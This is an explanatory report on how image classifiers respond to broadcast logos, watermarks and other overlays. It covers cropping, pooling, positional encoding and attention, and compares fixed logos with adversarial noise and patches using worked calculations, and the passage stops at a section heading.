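# Robustness of image classifiers to broadcast logos, watermarks and other overlays

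## What marks are placed on images, and what does robustness to them mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "parking meter" or "tabby cat". Many of these pictures have *overlays*, which are visible marks that somebody adds after capture, without regard to what the image shows. Examples include a television channel's logo, a photo agency's watermark, a date, a web address or a caption. People ignore overlays, but a neural network sometimes changes its answer because of one, even when the mark is small and far from the object. A classifier is robust to an overlay to the extent that its correct answers stay correct when the overlay is added.

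Few studies test classifiers with real broadcast logos. Most published detail about the logos comes from engineers who wanted to detect or remove them, and from broadcasters' production guides. There is more research on visible watermarks, but these are often larger than broadcast logos and placed differently.

### Overlays in use

A *broadcast logo*, known in the trade as a bug, is the small, often semi-transparent channel logo that a broadcaster keeps in one corner of the screen. Logo detectors exploit how little it moves. *Automatic TV Logo Detection and Classification in Broadcast Videos* (Özay and Sankur, 2009) samples one frame per second, extracts edges in the four corners only, and averages them over time, so that the moving programme fades and the logo's outline remains. On 240 one-minute clips from 12 channels, the method found a logo within 15 seconds in 90 percent of cases. The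 paper also notes that logos partly or fully disappear during commercials, so a single channel supplies frames both with and without its mark.

Broadcast logos vary in position and appearance. Ekin and Braspenning (2006), in *Spatial detection of tv channel logos as outliers from the content*, designed their detector to handle transparent and animated logos because earlier methods assumed a stationary one. *Automatic TV Logo Identification for Advertisement Detection without Prior Data* (2021) describes eight European streams, six of which had a logo in a fixed position. One stream, from the Portuguese channel RTP1, switched at random between the ordinary logo and a sixtieth-anniversary version. Eurosport's transparent logo blended into the sports footage behind it, and two channels showed a greyed logo while announcing upcoming programmes.

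Production rules largely determine where marks are placed. The European Broadcasting Union's *Safe areas for 16:9 television production* (2017) recommends keeping all graphics 5 percent in from each edge, or 96 pixels from the sides and 54 from the top and bottom of a 1920 by 1080 frame. NAB, the American broadcasters' association, describes a standard with the same margins for titles. The choice of corner varies. TV Technology's *Bugs in the System* (2005) gives the lower right as the common place, but Animal Planet chose the upper left for its new design in 2018, according to Discovery's *Text Protection & TV Rating Specs*. Discovery also reserves a rectangle of about half the frame for programme text and keeps overlays out of it, except for regulatory marks such as rating icons.

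Logos on a footballer's shirt or an advertising board are part of the scene rather than overlays, but the two kinds often appear in the same image. *Open Set Logo Detection and Retrieval* (2017) used 298 frames from televised sport containing 2,348 logos, about eight per frame. The most common types included station and programme overlays, perimeter advertising, and logos on clothing and equipment. Most logos covered only a tiny fraction of the picture.

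A *visible watermark* is text or a symbol visibly laid over an image to claim ownership. Dekel and Rubinstein (2017), in *Making Visible Watermarks More Effective*, call it the most common way to protect the copyright of the hundreds of millions of photographs and stock images offered online. It can be a small caption in one corner or a web of lines and text across the whole image, as on the stock agency previews described in SlashGear's *Removing Watermarks From Stock Photos Is Worryingly Easy* (2017). Stock watermarks are typically semi-transparent, with thin strokes and shadows that make them hard to erase. Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks*, found the mark in the same relative position in every stock collection they observed on the web. This consistency let them reconstruct a watermark from a few hundred images and then subtract it.

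Watermarks also cluster by source. Ma, Zhao and Bolin (2019), in *An End-to-End Solution for Effectively Demoting Watermarked Images in Image Search*, collected 30 search results for each of 200 queries at Microsoft and found watermarks on about 10 percent of the images. In their much larger training set, they classed about 4,700 of 272,000 web domains as watermark sources because each had more than five images and over 90 percent of them were marked. A watermark can therefore indicate where an image comes from and, through that, what it shows. This is how a watermark could become a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it.

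The remaining overlays are mostly text. A camera's date stamp is usually a short row of opaque digits in a lower corner, and the digits change while the position stays fixed. A web address tends to run along an edge or across a corner and is identical on every image from the same site. Captions vary the most. Subtitles change every few seconds, and a news programme's "lower third", the strip that names a speaker or a story, can span the full width of the screen.

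Two other techniques are also called watermarks but fall outside the subject of this report. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixel values for software to read, and a model watermark is a pattern of behaviour that a developer trains into a network to prove ownership of it.

### What a classifier computes

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called features, from those of the previous layer. Early features respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, while later ones respond to textures, parts and whole objects. The last layer combines the final features into one raw score per class, called a *logit*, and the network predicts the class with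 the highest logit.

Software usually turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax, a step that *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) describes as typical of convolutional networks. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives logits of 7.1 for "parking meter", 5.9 for "traffic light" and 2.0 for "mailbox". The probabilities are about 76, 23 and under 1 percent. The *margin*, the logit of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up, is 1.2. If an overlay lowers the first logit by 0.7 and raises the second by 0.6, they become 6.4 and 6.5, and the prediction changes to "traffic light".

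Most image classifiers use one of two designs. One is the convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The next layer does the same with the results, so its features depend on a wider area of the image. Near the end, many of these networks average each feature over all positions and compute the logits from the averages.

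A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for a 224 by 224 image. It converts each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights computed from the lists themselves. The network then computes the logits from a summary of the patches.

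Training adjusts the weights in either design until the right class tends to get the highest logit on labelled examples. Both designs apply the same arithmetic to overlay pixels as to all other pixels.

### How a logo changes a pixel

Let x be the original image, L the logo, M a mask that equals 1 where the logo lies and 0 elsewhere, and a the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). The marked image x' is, pixel by pixel and colour by colour,

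x' = (1 - aM)x + aML.

If a white logo (L = 1) at half opacity (a = 0.5) covers a dark pixel with brightness 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel's new brightness is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. On the scale from 0 to 255 that image files use, it rises from 51 to 153. Outside the logo, M is 0 and pixels keep their values.

Rearranging the formula gives the change in each pixel, x' - x = aM(L - x), which depends on the background as well as the logo. The dark pixel rose by 0.4, but a bright pixel of 0.9 under the same logo rises by only 0.05, to 0.95. A white logo therefore nearly vanishes against snow or sky, and the same mark alters different images by different amounts. The logo also reduces contrast in the detail beneath it, so two neighbouring pixels that differed by 0.1 now differ by 0.05.

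Watermark researchers use the same model with small variations. Dekel and colleagues vary the opacity from pixel to pixel to allow for soft edges and shadows; in the formula above, a mask with values between 0 and 1 has the same effect. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, use exactly this formula with white handwritten digits as the mark. Some papers use the terms for blending inconsistently. *Adv-watermark* (2020) calls its blending value "transparency" although a higher value makes the mark more opaque, and *WDNet* (Liu, Zhu and Bai, 2020) uses both "opacity" and "transparency" for the same symbol.

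The standard watermark collections, built for training removal software, contain a far wider range of marks than television does. Liu and colleagues pasted 200 coloured logos onto photographs at random sizes, places and angles, with blending values between 0.3 and 0.7. *Removing Interference and Recovering Content Imaginatively for Visible Watermark Removal* (2023) uses blending values from 0.1, which is barely visible, to 1. In the hardest set of *Split then Refine* (2020), the watermark's size is 60 to 85 percent of the host image's. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) puts opaque marks on pictures from ImageNet, the labelled photo collection on which many classifiers train. A classifier's results on images like these would be a poor guide to how it handles a faint logo fixed in one corner.

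### A running example

A 40 by 40 pixel logo placed 8 pixels from the top and left edges of a 224 by 224 image is a simple case for calculations. It covers 1,600 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 3.2 percent. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, it overlaps 9 of the 196 patches and completely fills 4.

The example mark is large by television standards. A logo of 150 by 100 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 frame covers 0.7 percent, less than a quarter of the example's share. The example also sits slightly closer to the edge than the EBU's 5 percent margin, which would be about 11 pixels at this scale. Some production guides give real sizes. Discovery specifies the size of its parental-rating icons to the pixel, and Socialive, a video-production service, suggests dimensions for its customers' graphics.

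| Mark | Size in pixels | Image | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 40 × 40 | 224 × 224 | 3.2% |
| Small broadcast logo | 150 × 100 | 1920 × 1080 | 0.7% |
| Discovery, small rating icon | 213 × 140 | 1920 × 1080 | 1.4% |
| Socialive, corner logo | 200 × 200 | 1920 × 1080 | 1.9% |
| Discovery, large rating icon | 362 × 239 | 1920 × 1080 | 4.2% |
| Socialive, full-width lower third | 1920 × 225 | 1920 × 1080 | 20.8% |

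How the software prepares a frame matters as much as the size of the logo. If it resizes the whole television frame to 224 by 224 pixels, the 150 by 100 logo shrinks to roughly 18 by 21 pixels and still covers 0.7 percent of the image. If it first crops to the central square, it discards 420 columns on either side, including a logo 96 pixels from the edge. Centre cropping is common; Ma and colleagues used it even for a network meant to find watermarks. An experiment that pastes the logo on after cropping, as the running example does, therefore tests a harder case than some real systems face.

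### Measuring robustness

A classifier is robust to an overlay on a single image if it labels the image correctly both with and without the overlay. *SLANT* (2024), a toolkit for studying logos, divides an image into the signal needed to recognise the class and the spurious signal from graphic symbols. In one of its examples, a model trained on images and text mistakes the red, green and blue of an organisation's logo for a traffic light and misses the parking meter in the picture. A robust classifier's answer would not change because of the spurious signal. This is a fair requirement only if the signal needed to recognise the class is still visible. An opaque watermark across most of the frame may hide the object, in which case a person would fail too.

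There are several ways to measure a logo's effect over a whole test set, and they can give quite different impressions. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly without the logo and 760 with it.

| | Right with logo | Wrong with logo |
|---|---|---|
| Right without logo | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong without logo | 20 | 180 |

*Clean accuracy*, the share of images without an added overlay that the classifier labels correctly, is 80 percent. With the logo, accuracy falls to 76 percent, a loss of 4 percentage points. The logo made 60 correct answers wrong, but the net loss is smaller because it also made 20 wrong answers correct. Those 20 corrections do not necessarily mean that the classifier recognised the objects any better, since the logo may only have lowered the logit of the wrong class that previously ranked highest.

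The *flip rate* is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the overlay is added. Here it is at least 8 percent, because the overlay broke 60 correct answers and repaired 20 wrong ones. It may be higher, because some of the 180 images that were wrong both times may have moved from one wrong class to another. If 30 of them did, the flip rate is 11 percent. The flip rate counts every changed prediction, whereas accuracy loss measures only the net damage. It also needs no correct labels, so the owner of an unlabelled video archive can compute it.

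Both numbers describe one logo at one place and opacity. With many marks, a tester can report the average result, the result for the most harmful mark, or the share of images that the classifier gets right under every mark. These figures can differ greatly. Suppose each of ten logos makes the classifier get 60 of the 800 originally correct images wrong, and no image is affected by more than one logo. Accuracy on those 800 images is then 92.5 percent both on average and under the most harmful logo, but only 200 of them, or 25 percent, are classified correctly under all ten.

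*Adv-watermark* searches for the worst case by varying the position and transparency of ordinary marks, including the logos of five universities, to cause errors. The logo keeps its normal appearance, unlike adversarial noise, which is a faint change spread over the image and computed to make a given model fail. *InVID TV Logo Dataset v1.0* contains 503 templates of real channel logos, extracted from videos, which can be used to measure average robustness instead.

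Which figure matters depends on who controls the mark. A service that accepts uploads from strangers has reason to care about the worst case, because an uploader can try many placements and keep the one that works. A broadcaster that classifies its own footage has one logo in one corner and needs the result for that logo, which could be bad even if the average over 503 others is good.

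## How can a small mark in one corner change the prediction for the whole image?

A logo can affect a prediction only if its pixels reach the network, and preprocessing often removes them first. If they reach it, the network combines a few altered features with many unaltered ones. How much a small mark can change the prediction depends on how the network combines these features, which differs between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

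### Cropping and resizing

For many classifiers, software first shrinks the image until its shorter side has a set length, then cuts a square out of the middle. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation lists a shorter side of 256 pixels and a 224-pixel square with the older set of trained weights. A 1920 by 1080 frame becomes 455 by 256, and the crop keeps the middle 224 columns, or 49 percent of the width. This removes about 487 columns from each side of the original frame, including the corner logo.

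How much of a mark the crop removes depends heavily on the picture's shape. The same software trims only 6.25 percent off each edge of a square photograph, so most of a mark that begins 5 percent in would remain. Cropping also leaves part of a wide graphic in the image. A full-width lower third, 225 pixels high and flush with the bottom of a television frame, loses its two ends and its lowest 68 rows, but the rest still fills 17 percent of the cropped image.

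Recent models vary in how they prepare images. *COOkeD* (2025), a method for spotting images that belong to none of a classifier's classes, shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and crops to a square, both for standard classifiers and for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Google DeepMind models, also trained on images and text, whose fixed-size versions squeeze the whole picture into a square. A variant called NaFlex keeps the picture's proportions almost unchanged. With a limit of 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it resizes a television frame to 336 by 192 pixels.

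| Preparation of a 1920 × 1080 frame | Width kept | Corner logo |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights: shorter side to 256, crop to 224 | 49% | removed |
| ResNet-50, default weights: shorter side to 232, crop to 224 | 54% | removed |
| COOkeD: shorter side to 224, crop to 224 | 56% | removed |
| SigLIP 2, fixed size: squeeze to a square | 100% | kept |
| SigLIP 2, NaFlex: keep the proportions | 100% | kept |

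The size of a prepared image does not always show whether it was cropped or squeezed. In Hugging Face's documentation for *DINOv3*, a family of image models from 2025, a 640 by 480 photograph enters the network at 224 by 224, which either method could produce. According to PyTorch, there is no standard way to prepare images for its pretrained models. Anyone testing a classifier on television frames should therefore look at the prepared images first, because a flip rate of zero may only mean that the crop removed the logo.

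Cropping has probably kept some overlays from influencing ImageNet classifiers. Many photographs in the ImageNet class "carton" have a Chinese-character watermark near the centre, and often a web address or date stamp in the lower right corner. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, consider it unlikely that networks use the corner marks, because the usual centre crop removes them. The central watermark remains after the crop, and VGG16, an older convolutional network, uses it as a cue.

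*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats both the watermark and the web address as cues that a model may learn. Its argument about the corner marks is based on their position, not on a comparison of predictions with and without them. Networks are commonly trained on randomly placed crops, as the standard classifiers in COOkeD mostly are, and some of those crops include a corner. A network could therefore learn to associate a web address with cartons without this showing in tests on centre crops. The association might then affect its predictions when it is given whole images.

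Some systems crop images deliberately. *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation* (2026) calls this a common heuristic against the corner badges and banners on shop photographs, and tests centred squares with sides of 90 and 80 percent of the image's shorter side. Such light crops would do little about the logo in the running example, which starts 8 pixels from the top and left edges. The 90 percent crop trims 11 pixels from each edge and leaves 85 percent of the logo. After the software enlarges the crop to full size, the logo covers 3.3 percent of the image, up from 3.2 percent. The 80 percent crop leaves 41 percent of the logo, which then covers 2.0 percent of the image. Tighter crops remove more of the logo but also more of the scene. The 256-to-224 procedure discards 57 percent of a television frame's area and may cut out a presenter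 standing at the side along with the logo.

Squeezing the whole frame into a square keeps the logo but blurs it. Reducing a 1920 by 1080 frame to 224 by 224 shrinks widths by a factor of 8.6 and heights by 4.8. A vertical stroke 4 pixels wide shrinks to about half a pixel and loses roughly half its contrast as it blends with its surroundings. At 512 by 512, the largest size for which Tschannen and colleagues report results, a 150 by 100 logo measures 40 by 47 pixels, and its letters may remain legible. A higher input resolution can therefore preserve more detail in both the object and the logo.

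### What averaging does to a local change

By the time a convolutional network averages its features, the image has often become a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each with its own list of features. Because the logits are weighted sums of the averaged features, the network would get the same result by computing logits in every cell and averaging those. The margin between the right class and a wrong one is therefore

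margin = (d1 + d2 + ... + d49) / 49,

where each d is the amount by which one cell favours the right class over the wrong one.

The logo in the running example touches 4 of the 49 cells. Suppose that before the logo is added, every cell favours the right class by 3, so the margin is 3. The 45 cells without the logo still contribute 45 × 3 = 135. To change the prediction, the other four must together contribute less than -135, so they must favour the wrong class by more than 33.75 on average, which is 11.25 times the original margin.

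A typical broadcast logo would need a stronger effect to change the prediction. When the image is shrunk to 224 by 224, the 150 by 100 logo fits inside a single cell, which would have to favour the wrong class by more than 144. The required values are much smaller for images near the boundary between two classes. With a margin of 0.1, the four cells in the running example need to favour the wrong class by only 1.125 each. One would therefore expect a small logo to change mostly predictions that were already close.

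The calculation makes several simplifications. The evidence is rarely even across cells, since those over the object usually favour the right class more strongly than those over sky or wall. The logo may also raise the score of any of a thousand wrong classes, and only one of them has to outscore the right class to change the prediction. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that each cell depends only on its own 32 by 32 square of the image.

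In a real network, a cell depends on a much larger area, called its receptive field. After one 3 by 3 layer, the field is 3 pixels wide, and after a second it is 5. Later layers widen the field faster because the network shrinks the grid. Neighbouring cells in a 7 by 7 grid are 32 pixels apart, so another 3 by 3 layer at that stage widens the field by 64 pixels. Such a layer can spread the logo's influence from 4 cells to 9, and the next can spread it to 16.

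| Cells that the logo affects | How strongly each must favour the wrong class |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 144 |
| 4 | more than 33.75 |
| 9 | more than 13.3 |
| 16 | more than 6.2 |
| 25 | more than 2.9 |

The total change needed, summed over all cells, is 147 in every row, but a moderate change in 16 cells is easier to imagine than an extreme change in one. The arithmetic does not cover the trained weights, which determine whether the logo's influence grows or fades as it spreads.

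The simplification holds by design for some classifiers. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) presents BagNets, networks that compute the evidence for each class separately in each small patch of the image and then add it up. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNets ranked the right class among their top five for 80.5 percent of ImageNet images, about as often as AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, they did so for 87.6 percent.

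In a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, the running example's logo can't influence anything more than 32 pixels away from it. If the network took a patch at every possible position, the logo would touch one sixteenth of them, and each of those would have to favour the wrong class by more than 15 times the margin to change the prediction. However, a patch wholly inside the logo contributes evidence that is not checked against the rest of the picture. The paper also compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 and found many similarities in how they reach decisions. It is therefore plausible that ordinary convolutional networks also count local patterns wherever they occur, although the comparison used ImageNet photographs in general and did not test logos.

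### How a convolutional network encodes position

Convolutional networks encode position, which they get from the borders of the image, so a logo's effect can depend on which corner it is in, even aside from what it covers. Averaging over the grid doesn't prevent this, because it ignores only which cell the features are in, and the features themselves can change when the logo moves.

A 3 by 3 grid of weights centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the picture. Most networks fill the missing places with zeros, a practice called zero padding. If a layer averages each 3 by 3 neighbourhood of an image in which every pixel is 1, the result in the interior is 1. At an edge, three of the nine values are zeros, so the result is 0.67. In a corner, five are zeros, so it is 0.44. After a second such layer, the pixel one step in from the corner drops to 0.79. The effect of the border spreads further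 inward with every layer, so features differ by location even where the picture is uniform.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much position information trained networks contain. They froze the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152, both trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained a small added layer to turn each network's features into a map that brightens steadily from left to right. The correct map is the same for every picture, so a picture's content doesn't help to produce it. On photographs, the rank correlation with the correct map, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 using ResNet features and 0.74 using VGG features. When the added layer worked directly on the image, the correlation was 0.01. With ResNet features from all-black images it was 0.99, so the position information must have come from the network.

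A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and Jia, 2021), confirmed that the position information comes from zero padding and found that networks without padding do not encode position. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), this information survives averaging because different features encode different locations. For instance, one feature may respond to a pattern mainly in the upper left and another to the same pattern in the lower right. After averaging, the active cell can no longer be identified, but the active feature can, and it indicates roughly where the pattern was.

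A convolutional network can treat a shape in the upper left corner differently from the same shape in the middle. Broadcast logos stay in one corner for years, so a network could learn to respond to a particular logo in a particular place. The experiments on position used photographs and blank or noisy images without added logos, so they show only that information about position is available to the network.

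### How attention spreads a mark's influence

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) points out that a vision transformer's receptive field covers the entire image. A patch in one corner can therefore influence a patch in the opposite corner within a single layer.

Attention also lets a region's weight depend on its content. For each patch being updated, the layer computes a score for every patch and passes the scores through a softmax to get weights that add up to 1. If all scores are equal, the 9 patches that the running example's logo overlaps receive 4.6 percent of the weight, in proportion to their number. If their scores are 3 higher than the rest, each counts about 20 times as much as an ordinary patch and together they receive 49 percent. If their scores are 3 lower, they receive 0.2 percent. With plain averaging, 4 cells out of 49 always receive 8.2 percent, whatever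 they contain.

Models often use attention to produce the final summary of the image too. Tschannen and colleagues use an attention layer to combine the patches in SigLIP 2. DINOv3's vision transformers have a separate list of numbers for the whole image, called the class token. This token exchanges information with the patches through attention and can be used for classification.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared transformers with convolutional networks on images in which some patches had been changed. When the patches had natural corruptions, attention gave them little weight, which helped the transformers. When the patches were adversarial, meaning visible patterns whose pixels an attacker had computed to make the model fail, attention shifted towards them and the model made mistakes. A broadcast logo doesn't quite match either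 case. It is not an attack, but it has sharp edges, strong colours and often letters, which could attract more attention than a blurred or noisy patch does.

A mark's alignment with the patch grid can also matter. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) reports that an adversarial pattern made for one position in a transformer's input also works at other positions if it lines up with the patches. Moving an ordinary logo by a few pixels changes how the patch borders cut through it, so a test that moves a logo should move it by whole patches.

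### Three causes and the controls that separate them

A logo may change a prediction because it hides something useful, because it is unfamiliar and disturbs the classifier's features, or because it resembles evidence for another class. The remedies differ: training on more marks may help with unfamiliar shapes, for example, but it cannot restore a part of the object that an opaque logo covers.

A small mark in a corner usually has little effect just by hiding part of the image. If the logo in the pooling calculation wiped out all the evidence in its four cells, so that they favoured neither class, the margin would fall only from 3 to 2.76 and the prediction would stay the same. Hiding can still change the prediction when the mark covers a decisive detail, such as the head of a bird in the upper left of the frame.

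An unfamiliar mark can have a larger effect because it can push features to values that are rare in the training images. The final layer still turns those values into logits, which may favour some class for no visible reason. The wrong predictions probably vary with the background and the model, although a network may also tend to assign strange inputs to one particular class.

False evidence pushes the prediction in a more definite direction than hiding the object does, because it raises the logit of one class or a few related ones. It can come from a link learned in training, like the one between the watermark and cartons, or from text, which some models can read. *SwordBench* (2026) uses see-through watermarks that spell the name of a class, such as "church" over a picture of something else. Accuracy drops sharply for certain pairs of object and word even though the object stays visible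 beneath the letters, so hiding probably doesn't explain the drop. But the benchmark deliberately uses the most harmful pairs, and its training images carry the name of their own class as a watermark to make the models more sensitive. Its results show that false evidence can outweigh a visible object, but not how often an ordinary logo does so.

Three control images help distinguish the causes in a given classifier. The simplest replaces the logo with a grey box of the same size in the same place. If the logo is semi-transparent or irregular, the grey replacement should have the same mask M and opacity a. The blended image is then (1 - aM)x + aMg, where x is the original picture and g is the grey. Because x contributes as much as it does under the logo, both marks hide the same detail. If the logo does more harm than the grey version, the extra harm must come from the logo's colours or shapes.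 The grey shape is not entirely neutral, though, because it adds an outline that may disturb the features.

The scrambled logo is closer to the real one. The tester cuts the logo into small tiles and shuffles them, which preserves its colours and average brightness but breaks up its letters and shapes. The tiles have to be small because BagNets classify well from patches 17 pixels wide, so a tile that size could still contain a recognisable pattern. For the running example, 25 tiles of 8 by 8 pixels would be reasonable. Scrambling leaves evidence from colour intact, though, so if red, green and blue are enough to suggest a traffic light, as in the SLANT example, the shuffled logo may suggest one too.

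Moving the same logo tests whether its position matters. In the running example, moving it from 8 to 168 pixels from the top and left leaves its alignment with the 16-pixel patches and 32-pixel cells unchanged. The logo should not cover the object in its new position, because hiding part of the object could also change the prediction.

| Main cause | Grey box, same place | Scrambled logo, same place | Logo moved off the object |
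|---|---|---|---|
| Hides something useful | similar harm | similar harm | less harm |
| Unfamiliar pattern | usually less harm | similar harm | often similar harm |
| False evidence from shape or text | less harm | less harm | similar harm, unless the link depends on position |

Suppose that a logo causes errors on 60 of 800 correctly classified images, as in the earlier example, and that the grey box causes 15 errors, the scrambled logo 25 and the moved logo 55. Hiding part of the image would then explain only a minority of the errors, and the logo's colour and contrast a few more. Most would depend on how the logo's parts are arranged, and few on which corner it is in. If most of the 60 wrong answers fell into one class, the likely cause would be that the logo acts as false evidence for that class. Errors scattered over many classes would point to a general disturbance of the features.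 These counts do not give the exact share of errors due to each cause, because the grey box may cause errors on images that the logo does not affect. The tester should therefore compare the versions image by image and record how each logit changes, even where the prediction stays the same.

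## How does a fixed logo differ from adversarial noise?

A broadcast logo and adversarial noise can both change a classifier's output without confusing a person, but only the noise is designed to cause errors. An attacker can set every pixel value to fool a particular model, whereas a broadcaster designs a logo once, for viewers, and leaves it in a corner of the frame.

Most published experiments fall between a fixed logo and adversarial noise. They use patches with computed pixels, real watermarks in carefully chosen positions, or logos picked because they cause errors. Their success rates don't measure how often an ordinary channel logo changes a classifier's prediction.

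### From computed noise to an ordinary logo

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, describe the traditional way to compute adversarial noise. The attacker starts from an image x and searches for a changed image x' that maximizes the probability of a chosen wrong class, without changing any pixel value by more than a small limit, ε. This noise is called *norm-bounded* because the limit applies to a norm, a measure of the change's overall size. The attacker repeats the computation for every image.

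A *universal perturbation* is a single faint pattern v that changes a classifier's label for most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions: the size of v must stay under a limit, and the classifier must label x + v differently from x for at least a stated share of images x. They computed patterns from 10,000 training photographs and added them to 50,000 others. The patterns changed between 78 and 94 percent of the labels given by six convolutional networks of the time, even though they changed no pixel value by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255.

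A fixed logo, like a universal perturbation, is the same on every image. But the perturbation adds the same numbers to every image, whereas the change a logo makes depends on the background. The logo also wasn't designed to fool a network.

An *adversarial patch* changes only one area of an image, but the attacker may set the pixels there to any value, so the change need not be faint. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that one printed sticker would work in new scenes. VGG16 labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they placed the sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence.

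An attacker can keep a real watermark's design and optimise only its position or opacity. Someone with a collection of logos can instead fix the position and pick the logo that causes the most errors. A logo may also be present without anyone having used the classifier's outputs to choose its design, position or opacity.

| Perturbation | What may change | What somebody optimises | Free choices in a 224 × 224 image |
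|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded noise | every pixel, slightly | all pixel values, for each image | 150,528 numbers |
| Universal perturbation | every pixel, slightly | all pixel values, once for all images | 150,528 numbers |
| Adversarial patch, 40 × 40 | one area, without a limit on size of change | the pixel values in that area | 4,800 numbers |
| Real watermark, optimised placement | one area, with a given design | position and opacity | 3 numbers |
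| Logo picked for causing errors | one area, usually in a fixed place | which logo to use | 1 choice from a list |
| Logo that is simply there | one area, with a given design and place | nothing | none |

Some methods combine features from several rows. *LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attacks video classifiers by choosing a logo, its size and its position, and then altering its colours and pixels. The result still looks like a logo near a corner, but it is closer to an adversarial patch than to a channel's own mark.

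### How large is the change?

Two norms are common in this research. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The logo in the running example covers 1,600 pixels, or 4,800 values. If each value changes by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, the L2 size is

√4,800 × 0.5 ≈ 34.6.

Noise that changes all 150,528 values by 4/255, or about 0.016, has an L2 size of

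√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1.

| Measure | Logo | Noise of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 4,800 | 150,528 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| L2 size | 34.6 | 6.1 |
| Sum of all changes, ignoring sign | 2,400 | 2,361 |

If the logo's changes vary in size but still average 0.5, its L2 size and largest change are both even greater than if it changed every value by 0.5.

Suppose a method proves that no noise of up to 4/255 per value can change the prediction for a certain image. The proof covers only versions of the image in which every value stays within 4/255, or about 0.016, of the original. The logo moves values 32 times as far, so the proof doesn't show whether the classifier can handle it. A white logo over a pixel of brightness 0.2 would stay within the limit only if its opacity were under 2 percent, and viewers would hardly see it.

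A small, semi-transparent broadcast logo that covers 18 by 21 pixels after resizing and changes each value by 0.2 has an L2 size of only 6.7, about the same as the noise. But its largest change is still 13 times the limit, so the proof doesn't cover it either. Certified patch defences suit logos better because they limit the area of a change but not its strength.

The mismatch comes from using a norm to approximate what people notice. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out that images a small distance apart look alike, but so can images a large distance apart, such as a photograph and a slightly rotated copy, which differ in nearly every pixel. They also found that robustness to pixel noise was largely independent of robustness to rotations and shifts. Neither test used overlays, but the same problem with norms applies to a logo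 that viewers no longer notice.

### Why a larger change can do less harm

A logo may have an L2 norm nearly six times that of adversarial noise and still be much less likely to change the prediction. The effect depends on how closely the change to the image lines up with the directions in which the classifier is sensitive.

As a simplified example, suppose that raising any pixel value by 1 would move the margin by 0.01, up for half of the values and down for the other half. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change push the margin down. Noise whose changes add up to 2,361 then lowers the margin by 2,361 × 0.01 = 23.6. A 40 by 40 patch with changes of 0.5 and the right signs lowers it by about the same amount, 24.0.

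An ordinary logo's changes have no particular relation to the signs, so most of them cancel out. If the signs were random, the logo would typically move the margin by 0.01 times the L2 size of its changes, or about 0.35, up or down with equal probability. Random noise of 4/255 would typically move the margin by 0.06. An image with a margin of 3 would keep its classification under the logo or the random noise, but not under either of the optimised changes.

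Real networks don't respond linearly to changes as large as 0.5. A logo's pixels also aren't random, because they form edges and letters that a network's features respond to. If a logo resembles evidence for another class, it partly matches the changes the classifier is sensitive to, even though nobody designed it that way. The calculation therefore suggests why a typical logo should be weaker than a patch of the same size, but it can't rule out a logo that happens to have a strong effect.

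Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a universal perturbation and random noise on CaffeNet, a convolutional network. Both had an L2 size of about 7.8, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The universal perturbation changed 85 percent of predictions, and the random noise changed 10 percent. They estimate that for most ImageNet photographs, random noise would need an L2 size of about 78 to change the prediction. By the formula they use, the smallest change that would alter the prediction is about 388 times smaller, or 0.2. The logo in the running example has an L2 size of 35, which is far above the smallest harmful change but below the estimate for random noise.

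In the same study, universal perturbations caused most photographs to be classified into a few dominant classes, although the method did not target those classes. Therefore, if a classifier misclassifies many images with a logo as the same class, this does not prove that the logo resembles that class.

### Computed patches the size of a logo

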